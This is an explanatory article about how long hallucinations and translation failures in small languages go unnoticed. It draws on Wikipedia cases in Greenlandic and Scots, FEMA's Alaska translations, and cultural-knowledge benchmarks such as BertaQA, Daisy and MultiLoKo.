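The error share of 1 in 10,000 is for one specific mistake, such as giving the wrong year for the parliament. The share of answers with any hallucination is far higher. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), 251 of 800 real exchanges (31.4%) contained a hallucination.

Ten thousand days is about 27 years, longer than any chatbot is likely to stay in service. If useful reports arrive at random at this rate, the chance of getting at least one within a year is 3.6%. The developer would usually replace the model before learning of the error, and the next model might or might not repeat it.

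The formula also assumes that a developer looks into a problem after one useful report. If the developer needs five reports, the average wait becomes 10 days in the large language and 137 years in the small one.

### How much comes from volume

The wait is 5,000 times as long in the small language, with the difference in volume contributing a factor of 1,000 and the difference in understanding a factor of 5. If understanding were equal (0.5 in both), the wait in the small language would be 2,000 days, and if volume were equal, it would be 10 days.

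Dividing up the difference in days instead would be misleading, because each factor's share depends on which one changes first. Raising understanding from 0.1 to 0.5 first cuts the small language's wait by 8,000 days. Raising volume to match the large language first cuts it by 9,990 days, and the same improvement in understanding then saves only another 8. Still, it is easier for a developer to hire someone who reads the language than to get a thousand times as many questions in it.

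A higher error rate can shorten the wait for an error to appear. If a model answers one relevant question a day in a small language, and gives the wrong year in 1 of 500 answers instead of 1 in 10,000, the average wait falls from 10,000 days to 500. But a model that errs more often may be making more kinds of mistakes, each as rare as before. Then the wait for any particular mistake stays the same, and more mistakes go unnoticed.

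### Does a longer wait do more harm?

Low volume makes the wait longer, but it also means that fewer people get the false answer each day. In the formula, these effects cancel exactly. The number of false answers that users receive before the first useful report is, on average,

$$\frac{1}{c \times r \times u}$$

and volume doesn't appear in it. That is 2,000 false answers in the large language and 10,000 in the small one. The entire difference comes from understanding. If the small language had equally good readers at the developer, its users would also receive 2,000 false answers, spread over five and a half years instead of two days.

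This is a strong objection to treating the 27-year figure as a measure of harm. But 2,000 false answers reach a much larger share of a small community than of a large one. A speaker who uses the chatbot regularly also faces the same risk per answer as anyone else, but for years instead of days.

### When speakers switch to English

Many speakers of small languages may ask their factual questions in English. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 university students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba), a Creole with about 250,000 to 350,000 speakers. Most of the students use the Creole with family (73.8%) and friends (83.3%), but 66.7% named English as their usual language with AI.

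The developer's staff are much more likely to read a report about an English answer than one about an answer in a small language. If users switch to English, errors that appear in both languages could therefore be noticed sooner. But if two thirds of the small language's questions move to English, errors that appear only in the small language take three times as long to be noticed.

The questions people still ask in a small language may also be the hardest to check. Each of the 42 students had one conversation with a chatbot about university life and another about local food and culture. The share of messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish averaged 15% in the first and 24% in the second. This is weak evidence, because the increase isn't statistically significant across all the students. It appeared among those who talked to GPT-5.5 but not among those who talked to Llama 4 Maverick, and the researchers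 hadn't assigned the models at random. The chatbot also opened every conversation in English, which may have encouraged the students to keep using it. The students were also multilingual, unlike people who speak only a small language and can't switch to another.

### Organized communities and shared errors

A well-organized community can shorten the wait a great deal. Suppose a group of volunteers, like those in Iceland, asks 100 of the small language's 10,000 daily questions. They recognize nine errors in ten, report every one they recognize and have a contact at the developer who understands the reports. A useful report from this group takes about 111 days, compared with 27 years from ordinary users, even though the group sees only 1% of the answers. These numbers are invented too, but the finding that checking depends so much on the person makes it plausible that a few determined people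 could matter more than thousands of casual users.

Testing by volunteers works only if they ask about the right things. A group of students might test grammar and school history for months without asking about fishing rights or children's medicines. Many languages also have no volunteer testers.

An error in a small language can be noticed sooner if it also appears in a larger one. If a model gives the same wrong year for a famous battle in English and Icelandic, English speakers will probably report it first. Icelandic speakers then wait no longer than English speakers for a fix, provided that the correction carries over to Icelandic, which isn't guaranteed. This helps with questions of global interest, but much less with questions about one community's customs, which few people ask in English. It doesn't help with errors in the small language itself, such as a wrong Irish word for "sandwich".

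### Bad grammar as a warning

Obvious grammar mistakes could lead readers to suspect factual errors in a small language. If readers check answers that look strange, an answer in broken Icelandic may get more scrutiny than a fluent one. As models learn to write the language better, readers would lose this warning, perhaps before the models get the facts right.

The nearest evidence concerns polished work in general. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or question its reasoning (by 3.1 points). Anthropic suggests that users may see less need to question work that looks finished, but notes that facts may matter less in such tasks or that users may test the result elsewhere. Behaviour was similar across six languages,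 all of them large. The study did not test whether bad grammar makes readers check the facts.

If bad grammar does warn users of errors, a better model's errors could last longer. In another invented case, an update halves how often the small language's users get a particular false answer, but its smoother writing lowers their chance of recognizing the error from 0.2 to 0.05. With reporting and understanding unchanged, the average wait for the first useful report rises from 5,000 days to 40,000, and users receive four times as many false answers in that time. It is unknown whether real updates have this effect. Bad grammar might also drive people to another language or prompt complaints about the grammar alone, in which case losing it would delay detection very little.

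### Finding one error and knowing the rate

Checking a random sample of answers can provide an estimate of the overall hallucination rate without any user complaints, even when individual errors take a long time to be noticed. The 800 exchanges mentioned earlier are enough to put the rate within about three percentage points of 31.4%, if they can be treated as independent and represent the answers of interest. A sample of that size would be nearly as informative in a language with 10,000 answers a day as in one with 10 million.

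But the same sample would probably miss a specific rare error. If 1 in 10,000 answers gives the wrong year for the parliament, a sample of 800 has only about an 8% chance of including that error. A small language could therefore have a well-measured hallucination rate while most of its individual errors remain undiscovered.

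## How long have failures in small languages gone unnoticed?

In the few cases with usable dates, between about a month and seven years passed before someone who could act on the failure recognized it. For most known cases, the delay can't be calculated because nobody recorded when the failure began.

The best-dated evidence comes from Wikipedia, which has a separate edition for each language that volunteers write and check. It keeps every saved version of a page, along with the time and the account that saved it, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person and leaves no public trace. People wrote many of the bad pages themselves or pasted them in from translation programs, so not all of them are hallucinations in the sense of false model output. But they give an idea of how long bad text in a small language can last where any speaker could have read and corrected it.

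### Greenlandic, Inuktitut and four African languages

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers. Around 2021 Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned it, took over managing its Wikipedia edition and deleted almost everything. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the articles, and more and more of the text came from translation programs. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Jacob Judah reported this in MIT Technology Review in September 2025, in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*.

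On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation, at first by experimental programs and later by tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that the only active administrator had to keep finding and deleting.

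The errors went undetected until around 2021, when Wehr, who could both read the articles and delete them, found them. It is unclear when they began. The Wikipedia edition was about 18 years old by then, so a few pages may have been wrong for that long. Ordinary readers can't see the histories of deleted pages, so the cleanup also hid much of the evidence from them. The four years before the edition closed don't count as detection delay because Wehr already knew about the problem. New machine translations kept arriving during that time, and one person had to catch them all.

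MIT Technology Review also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada. It estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

These estimates count machine-translated pages, and a machine translation can be correct. They can't be compared with each other because the Inuktitut figure leaves out very short pages and includes pages that are only partly machine-translated. Neither estimate has a start date. The volunteers for the African languages evidently knew about the problem already, so they may have lacked people to fix the pages more than people to notice them.

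### A third of Scots Wikipedia

In August 2020 a Reddit user called Ultach drew attention to the state of the Wikipedia in Scots, a close relative of English. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots had created nearly 23,000 of its articles, about a third of the total. According to Verdict, he made more than 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020. He seems to have meant well, but he translated word by word, and not always correctly, so the pages had English grammar with Scots words scattered through them.

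Sources disagree about when the Scots Wikipedia editor began, but 2013 is the more plausible date. That would make the delay about seven years. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) says he began around 2008, which would make it twelve years. But the Guardian gave his age as 19 when the story broke, so he would have been about seven in 2008.

Some readers of Scots Wikipedia had noticed the problem much earlier. The Scots Language Centre says that members of the Scots community had "long been pointing out" that something was wrong. In 2014 Jane C. Hu wrote in Slate that the site read like a transcription of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent. She also mentioned an editor who noticed that the text looked odd but wrongly concluded that the site was a practical joke and proposed closing it. Readers who have rarely seen written Scots can easily mistake bad Scots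 for normal Scots and so not report it.

People who did recognize the problem had few places to report it. According to *News and notes* (2020) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the teenager was one of only two active administrators of Scots Wikipedia at the time. A complaint made on the site could easily have gone to the person who had caused the problem. Nobody accused him of misusing his position, and he apologized and stopped editing once others told him how poor his Scots was.

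In Scotland's 2011 census, about 1.5 million people said they could speak Scots, so a lack of speakers can't explain the delay. But most of them also read English and can use the much larger English Wikipedia. In terms of the waiting-time formula in the previous section, Scots Wikipedia probably had few readers able to judge it, and hardly anyone who could both understand a complaint and act on it.

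Soon after the post appeared on Reddit, the other administrator answered questions there and asked for help, and Scots speakers and Wikipedia editors began to review the articles. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021.

### When a model and its test share a source

Faulty Wikipedia pages can cause further trouble because developers often train models on Wikipedia text, and many multilingual tests take their questions and correct answers from it. MultiWikiQA, which Thoresen and Smart used, covers 306 languages and so must draw on some very small editions. If a model learns a false statement from a page and a test takes its answer from the same page, the false statement will count as correct.

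Errors in a test's answer key could even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. Two models each answer 700 of the other 900 correctly. On the 100 bad questions, the first model gives the key's wrong answer 80 times, while the second gives the true answer 80 times. Each model's other 20 answers match neither the key nor the truth. The first model then scores 78% and the second 70%, but their true accuracies are 70% and 78%. Nobody could discover the reversal from the scores alone.

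False statements affect a test of faithfulness less, because the test only checks answers against the passage, but the passage must still make sense. If it is unintelligible, a model may fail because nobody could answer the question, which raises the model's apparent hallucination rate in that language.

Researchers can filter out poor pages, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did when they dropped articles that editors had tagged as unreferenced or unfinished. But this works only if competent editors have tagged the bad pages, and for years hardly anyone did so on Scots Wikipedia.

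*The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* (Wong, 2024), an article in The Atlantic, describes preliminary research which found that online text in low-resource languages is more likely to be a translation, often a poor one, than text in languages such as English. Mehak Dhaliwal, one of the researchers, told Wong that models trained on incorrect data tend to produce even more of it. If people publish that output and developers train on it, the errors could multiply in future models.

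The evidence for this loop is incomplete. Bad pages certainly existed, and both developers and test-makers use Wikipedia, so it is reasonable to infer that particular errors pass from small editions into models. But outsiders can't check which pages a model has seen, because developers of the largest models seldom publish their training data. A distinctive error would be good evidence. If a model put Canada's population at 41 when asked in Greenlandic, for example, the number would be hard to explain unless it came from Greenlandic Wikipedia. No published study seems to have traced an error from a small Wikipedia to a model in this way.

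### Disaster relief in Alaska

Outside Wikipedia, the failure with the clearest dates lasted only about a month. After Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company to translate information about applying for aid into two languages with far fewer speakers than Scots, Central Yup'ik (about 10,000) and Iñupiaq (about 3,000).

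The translations were gibberish. *Lost in translation* (2023), by KYUK, a public radio station in the region, quotes a supposed Yup'ik translation of "State News Desk" that meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". One Iñupiaq brochure used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, the wrong script for Iñupiaq, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

There is no evidence that a language model produced any of this. Thiessen (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’*, that the linguist Gary Holton searched an online archive and found the phrases in a collection of stories and interviews recorded in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. Somebody had apparently copied the words and strung them together at random. The company didn't explain how it happened. The case still resembles a hallucination in one important way,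 because an organization published text that it couldn't read and that looked like the right language to an outsider.

Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesman, told KYUK that he had been suspicious from the start because the Iñupiaq text looked like hieroglyphics to him. But he couldn't read Yup'ik, and the agency sent translations to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. In October, staff of Alaska's congressional delegation came across the Iñupiaq version at the largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives, and two of the offices told FEMA about the errors. FEMA took the documents off its website and hired an Alaskan company instead.

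The public found out only in January 2023, when KYUK broke the story. By October 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had opened a civil-rights investigation, according to KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after unintelligible disaster relief application information* (2023). The company's chief executive said she had overhauled how it vets translators.

FEMA heard about the problem so soon for at least two reasons. The text was nonsense throughout, so any speaker who looked at it would notice, and it reached people at the gathering who could contact the agency directly. A wrong deadline in otherwise good Yup'ik would probably have gone unnoticed for longer, and that sort of error is closer to what a modern language model produces.

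### A "fictional" language and 1,419 word lists

Chatbot failures are harder to date. Wong reported in April 2024 that a popular AI model had called Fon "a fictional language", although millions of people in Benin and neighbouring countries speak it. Bonaventure Dossou, a computer scientist whose mother speaks Fon, had recently learned of the error, and Wong was able to reproduce it. Wong doesn't name the model, so even its release date can't be used to set a limit on how long the error went unnoticed.

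Anyone with a reference work could have recognized this error without knowing Fon, so it probably went unnoticed because nobody had a reason to ask. David Adelani, a researcher in London, described to Wong a mistranslation that only a Yoruba speaker would notice. For a long time, though no more exact duration is given, translation programs turned "good morning" into a Yoruba phrase that can also mean that someone has died.

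Researchers can also find failures by testing for them. In *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?* (2023), Nguyen and Anderson tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 1,419 language varieties. They took the words for eye, fire, sun, moon and water from lists of basic words that linguists had already compiled. They asked GPT-3 to translate the words to and from English and to identify the language each word came from. They then asked it to translate its own answers back into English.

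| Task | Varieties with none of the five right | Varieties with all five right |
|---|---|---|
| Give the English meaning of a word | 1,272 (90%) | 29 |
| Give the word for an English meaning | 1,209 (85%) | 20 |
| Name the language of a word | 1,350 (95%) | 9 |
| Translate its own word back to the original meaning | 811 (57%) | 69 |

The last row measures consistency, and GPT-3 was more consistent than accurate. It translated at least one of its own words back to the original meaning in 608 varieties, but gave at least one correct word in only 210. So in at least 398 varieties, it got every word wrong but still translated at least one back to the intended meaning. Often the wrong word was a real word from another language, such as the Portuguese word for "moon" instead of the Hawaiian one. A user who checked such an answer by asking GPT-3 to translate it back into English would have found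 nothing wrong.

GPT-3 also denied 40 times that a real word existed, and it attributed some words to Sindarin, an invented language from Tolkien's books, or to Wakanda, a fictional country. These results appeared in June 2023, so a very similar kind of failure was in print ten months before the report about Fon, though the two reports may concern different companies' models.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its errors can have gone unreported for at most three years. Nguyen and Anderson tested a newer version, so the actual time was shorter. OpenAI may also have known about the errors earlier. The word lists were online while GPT-3 was being trained, 176 of them on Wikipedia, so anyone who thought of the experiment could have checked the answers without speaking the languages. GPT-3 is long out of date, and its scores don't show how accurate current models are.

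### Translation errors in English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia also had trouble with machine translation in 2026, and its case suggests that one advantage of a large language is having volunteer editors who check the translations. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit founded in 2022, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, now mostly with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* (2026) describes errors that volunteer editors found in these translations. Ilyas Lebleu looked up a page cited in a draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French noble family, and found that it didn't mention them. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

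Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list to see whether these were isolated cases, and found more errors. The editors then agreed that an OKA translator who receives four warnings in six months about content that fails verification will be blocked after the next such error. Other editors may then delete what the translator added, unless someone takes responsibility for it.

Editors complained about OKA's machine translations from the outset, according to a timeline in Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026). They reported quality problems with language models in 2025, and the new rule took effect on 22 February 2026. Even in the Wikipedia edition with the most editors, more than three years passed between the first complaints and a formal rule. A failure in a small language may therefore last a long time partly because of slow decisions, which happen everywhere.

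OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, gave his side in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), published on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog. In an evaluation of 119 articles, OKA's translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. About three quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. He concludes that nobody should publish such text unreviewed. He also points out that editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 published articles for issues such as fabricated citations, and argues that the problems weren't systematic.

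The second argument is weak, because the share of articles flagged is not the share with errors. Lebleu's spot check suggests that the real share was higher. If only 1% of the articles had serious problems, the chance of finding two or more bad ones in a random sample of five would be about one in a thousand. But Lebleu doesn't say how many articles the check covered, and editors may have listed suspicious ones first, so the check doesn't measure the real share either.

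The new rule covers only English Wikipedia, but about half of OKA's articles are in Spanish and Portuguese, according to Diff. Greenlandic Wikipedia had one administrator, whereas the English edition had editors who could read the French original, check the cited book and argue the case in public.

### The known delays

Each delay in the table ends when someone able to act on the failure recognized it or, if that date is unknown, when it was first reported publicly.

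| Case | Began | Recognized or reported | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Unknown | About 2021 | A new administrator who had learned the language, by reading the articles | Unknown |
| Inuktitut Wikipedia | Unknown | By September 2025 | MIT Technology Review, in an audit | Unknown |
| Four African-language Wikipedias | Unknown | By September 2025 | Volunteers working on them | Unknown |
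| Scots Wikipedia | 2013 (or about 2008) | August 2020 | Scots speakers earlier; then a Reddit user | About 7 years (or 12) |
| FEMA translations, Alaska | September or October 2022 | October 2022 | Congressional staff, at a gathering of Alaska Natives | About a month at most |
| Chatbot on Fon | Unknown | By April 2024 | A computer scientist from a Fon-speaking family | Unknown |
| GPT-3 on basic words | 2020 at the earliest | By June 2023 | Researchers, with existing word lists | 3 years at most |
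| OKA translations, English Wikipedia | 2022 | Apparently 2022 | Volunteer editors, by checking sources | Apparently under a year |

Having more speakers doesn't guarantee a shorter delay. Scots has over a hundred times as many speakers as Yup'ik and Iñupiaq together, but its failure lasted about 80 times as long. This fits the idea that being able to reach someone who can act matters more than the number of speakers. But these are only two cases, and the Alaskan text was much more obviously wrong.

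The delays also end at different points. FEMA's ended when people who knew about the failure told the agency, while the three years for GPT-3 end with a conference paper that OpenAI may not have read. The delay for Scots would be shorter if it ended when a speaker first noticed the failure.

### Undiscovered failures

Lists of known failures make the typical delay before discovery look too short, because they leave out failures that nobody has found yet. Suppose a new chatbot has 100 errors in a small language, of which 50 take one year to find and the other 50 take 20. After five years, people know about only the first 50, so the average delay seems to be one year when it is actually 10.5.

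Journalists' choices probably create the opposite bias. They are likely to cover a teenager who writes a third of an encyclopedia in a language he doesn't speak, but not a wrong date that someone corrects within a week. So the published cases are likely to be unusually large, strange or long-lasting. It is impossible to say which bias is stronger, so averaging the delays in the table would be pointless.

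Showing that errors last longer in small languages would also require similar errors in large and small languages, with dates for both. The closest match among these cases is English Wikipedia's trouble with OKA, but that involved fabricated citations in mostly readable articles, while many Greenlandic pages were unintelligible. No published study appears to have measured detection delay across languages. The claim that errors in small languages are found later therefore rests on the reasoning in the previous section and a handful of cases. There is much stronger support for the claim that models make errors more often in small languages.

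## What do cultural-knowledge tests reveal that other tests miss?

Cultural-knowledge tests can show whether a model knows facts recorded mainly in one small language. Most multilingual tests can't, because they are translations from English. A model can answer a Basque translation of "Who wrote the soundtrack for the James Bond series?" with a fact it learned from English text, as long as it understands the question. English text probably helps much less with "Where was Julian Retegi born?", a question about a champion of *pelota*, a Basque ball game.

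The possible answers to the Retegi question are Areso, Eratsun and Eraso, and few people outside the Basque Country could say which is right.

### The two-by-two design

A model may fail a local question in Basque because it doesn't know the fact or because it reads Basque badly. Researchers can tell these apart by asking local and global questions in both Basque and English. The difference in scores between the two languages on the same questions shows how much the model loses by working in Basque. The difference between local and global questions in English shows how much local knowledge it lacks, if the two sets are equally hard.

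*BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to Basque, a language with no known relatives. The test has 4,756 questions with three possible answers each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models of the time, and for one of them after further training on Basque text.

| Model | Local, Basque | Local, English | Global, Basque | Global, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
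| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5 | 72.2 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.3 | 71.9 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.4 | 59.6 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.4 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on Basque | 64.9 | 62.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored two or three points lower when the questions were in Basque instead of English, but about 20 points lower when they covered local instead of global topics. So it read Basque well but lacked knowledge of local topics. A translated test is roughly equivalent to asking only the global questions in Basque, where the model scored 89%, so such a test would have missed most of the problem.

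In English, Llama 2 70B scored 28.5 points lower on local questions than on global ones, and it lost another 11.8 points on the same local questions in Basque.

Its local-global gap is smaller in Basque (16.8 points) than in English, but that isn't a good sign. A model that picks at random gets a third of the answers right, so both Basque scores are being squeezed towards 33%. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows is

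$$k = \frac{s - 1/3}{1 - 1/3}$$

where *s* is its score. By this estimate, Llama 2 70B knew 24% of the local answers in English and 6% in Basque, compared with 67% and 31% of the global ones. Moving to Basque therefore cost it about three quarters of its local answers and about half of its global ones, although the raw scores fell more on the global questions. The estimates are rough, since a model can often rule out one option without knowing the answer.

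### Where the Basque questions came from

Etxaniz and colleagues collected the questions from public Basque sources that are no longer available. Those sources had already labelled the questions as local or global, graded their difficulty and divided them into eight subjects, such as music and dance or geography and history. Professional translators then produced the English version and dropped questions that can't be answered without knowing Basque.

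Both sets come from the same sources and have similar numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. This makes the comparison fairer than one between Basque trivia and an unrelated general test. The local questions may still be harder, and only scores from people who know both kinds of subject could rule that out. The sorting is also imperfect, since one of the local questions asks how many species of echidna there are.

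The researchers also searched the web for answers to 50 local questions that the best models got wrong. They found 24 fairly easily, but couldn't find 16 at all. Some of the others required several searches or a search in Basque. These questions were unusually difficult, so the overall share of local answers that can't be checked online is probably lower. But users are most likely to get false answers to questions like these.

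### What further training on Basque changed

The last row of the first table shows Latxa, which the same research group made by training Llama 2 further on Basque text, mostly news. This training raised the model's score on local questions by 27.5 points in Basque and by 13.5 points on the same questions in English. Learning to read Basque could explain the gain in Basque, but Llama 2 already read English well, so the model must have learned facts about the Basque Country from Basque text and used them in English.

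On global questions in English, the model lost 4 points, and its smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, lost 11. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that training on Basque text had made the model worse.

The transfer between languages was incomplete. At all three sizes, the Basque-trained model did slightly better on local questions when asked in Basque and on global questions when asked in English. The model seems to have recalled facts most easily in the language it learned them in.

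One common workaround is to machine-translate a question into English before the model answers it. This raised Llama 2 70B's score by 16.8 points on global questions, but by only 5.3 on local ones. It hurt the Basque-trained model. That model scored 62.6% on local questions translated into English by professionals and 46.3% on the same questions translated by machine. Only the translation differed, so machine translation itself lowered the score by 16 points. On global questions, it lowered the score by 8. Local questions are full of names of villages, dances and magazines, which a translation program can easily garble.

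### Newer models on the Basque test

The 2024 scores are now mostly outdated. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested models from late 2024 on the Basque version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80.5% of the local questions and 93.5% of the global ones correctly, while GPT-4o scored 74.8% and 91.0%. The gap had narrowed to 13 points for the better model.

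They also repeated the training experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, this time mixing English instructions with the Basque text. Its score on local questions rose from 53.5% to 77.7% in Basque and from 57.0% to 74.7% in English. Its score on global questions in English also rose, from 85.5% to 88.5%, so the damage from the earlier training isn't inevitable.

Small models can still be very weak on local questions. According to the 2026 model card for *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, the original 4-billion-parameter model answered 40.7% of the local questions and 65.1% of the global ones correctly. The adapted version scored 62.8% and 73.5%.

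There seem to be no published BertaQA scores for the largest models of 2026. These models may do much better, at least in bigger languages. CodeSOTA's *Polish Cultural Competency*, a page that collects test results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 97 out of 100 on a test of Polish language and culture. But far more text exists in Polish than in Basque, and that test also covers grammar and vocabulary.

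### Swedish facts that surface in one language

A model that gives a wrong answer may have learned the fact but fail to produce it when asked in a particular language or in a particular way. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) provides some evidence of this. Two student assistants wrote nearly 1,300 questions about Swedish sports events and the hosts of *Sommar i P1*, a radio programme in which public figures tell stories from their lives. The models had to write their own answers, in Swedish and then in English.

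Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the test, got 25% of the questions right in Swedish and 25% in English, but only about 68% of its correct answers in one language were also correct in the other. Calculated from the published percentages, that is about 221 questions right in both languages, 102 only in Swedish and 104 only in English. The model could produce the answer to 33% of the questions in at least one language. For about 16% of the questions, it had learned the fact but produced it in only one language. It failed the remaining 67% in both languages, probably in most cases because it had never learned the answer.

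Further training can also make a model lose facts. Kunz compared Llama-3-8B with a version that AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, had trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. In Swedish, the original got 257 questions right and the new version got 299. The new version gained 134 correct answers but lost 92 that the original had got right. For example, it no longer gave the park Slottskogen as the start of the Gothenburg half marathon, although the race is much better known in Sweden than abroad.

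The Swedish test has no global questions, so its low scores don't show that models know less about Sweden than about other places. Some questions are obscure even to Swedes, such as which brand of bicycle one man rides in a long-distance race. Models might do just as badly on equally obscure questions about British radio guests.

### Danish works that models have probably read about

Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) built *Daisy*, a Danish test, from the Danish Culture Canon, the Danish government's 2006 list of 108 important works. They had Gemma-3-27B write questions from the Wikipedia page for each work. A native Danish speaker with a background in anthropology then approved or corrected each of the 741 questions and answers.

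The best of the five models tested, Llama-3.3-70B, had an F1 score of only 0.27. F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, and 1 is a perfect match. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the models had almost certainly seen Danish Wikipedia in training, so the facts must be too weakly represented to retrieve reliably.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than this. A model can learn almost nothing from a page that appears once in its training data, so a fact can be in the data but absent from the model. Asking the same questions in English, or offering several answers to choose from, could help show whether the model learned the fact. Daisy does neither, so it can't distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it learned but failed to recall.

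The scores may also make the models look worse than they are. Question writers had to give people's full names, such as "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig" for the poet N.F.S. Grundtvig, but models were told to write names as Danish texts usually do. A model that correctly answers "N.F.S. Grundtvig" would share one word with the full name and score 0.33, unless the annotator had shortened the name in the reference answer. An F1 of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the answers were false.

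When Nielsen and colleagues asked five models who composed *Telegrafgalop*, each gave a different name. Gemma named Holger Danske, a hero from legend, when asked who wrote the poem *Myggesang*.

### Recognizing a god and naming one

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tried to measure directly whether models hold knowledge of mythology that they fail to produce. They took 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and found the figure who fills each one in ten mythologies, including Greek, Finnish, Ukrainian and Chinese. They then tested 18 open models on these figures in three ways.

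In the first test, a simple classifier learned to guess a figure's culture from the model's internal activity while the model processed the figure's name and role. In the second, the model chose the right figure from the ten that fill the same role in different mythologies. In the third, it had to name the figure without any options. The average scores were 79% for the classifier, 67% for choosing and 26% for naming. For one model, Phi-4, they were 86%, 86% and 31%.

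Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the cultural knowledge but fail to use it when they generate an answer. But the three tasks require different amounts of knowledge. A classifier given only the letters of a name scores 60%, since Finnish names look different from Greek ones. Choosing from a list also takes less knowledge than generating an answer. If the options for the Finnish sky god are Ukko, Zeus, Jupiter and seven others, a model can choose correctly by recognizing Ukko as Finnish, even if it can't identify him as the sky god. Some of the drop from 67% to 26% could come from knowledge that the models never had.

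The comparison of languages is better evidence that the model has some knowledge it fails to produce. When a figure counted as known if the model could name it in either English or the culture's own language, the score was 8 points higher than in the better language alone. Asking more questions in English didn't have the same effect. The model named Greek figures 24 points more often in English than in modern Greek. It named Finnish figures 6 points more often in Finnish, but this is hardly more than noise, because the results for Mesopotamian figures differed by 4 points between two sets of questions that were both in English.

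When a model failed to name a figure in response to any of a question's five phrasings, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. A user who rephrased the question would therefore often get a different answer and might become suspicious.

Context can also bring out knowledge that the language of a question alone doesn't. When Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. "Orange" isn't necessarily a hallucination, since pumpkins are orange in many places, but it is of little use to someone in Japan. The study also tested models in English and the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Most models did at least 10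 points better in English with such a sentence than in the local language without one.

### Many languages at once

Basque, Swedish and Danish are all European languages, but *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) applied the two-by-two design to 31 languages. Annotators went through each language's most visited Wikipedia pages and removed those on subjects of worldwide interest. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions in each language about paragraphs from the remaining pages. Human translators translated the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages.

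Models from early 2025 and before scored poorly on this test. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 34.4%, with a 35-point gap between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o averaged 34.0%, with a 49-point gap. For most languages, models did better on the local questions in the local language than in English, by 6 points on average for Gemini.

This is the reverse of what Etxaniz and colleagues found for models without special Basque training. Those models may have been too weak in Basque to benefit from using it. That would fit the 31-language results, where the local language's advantage mostly disappeared in languages with very low scores. The methods also differ, since the models had to write an answer that exactly matched one on a list, and they may have spelled local names differently in English.

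Hupkes and Bogoychev also measured how much a translated test can misstate a model's performance in a language. GPT-4o's scores on questions translated from English and on local questions differed by as much as 22 points. The translated score was higher in some languages and lower in others, so the differences almost cancelled out across languages, and the ranking of the models didn't change. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing the best model on average, but not for predicting how well it will serve speakers of a particular language.

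*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense in 141 language varieties, using questions written by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. One part uses the same culturally neutral questions in 131 of them. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy on this part differed by up to 68% between languages. Since the questions are the same and need no local knowledge, that gap probably comes mostly from weak command of the language. GPT-4 Turbo showed the opposite pattern in Basque, with good command of the language but missing facts, so neither weakness implies the other.

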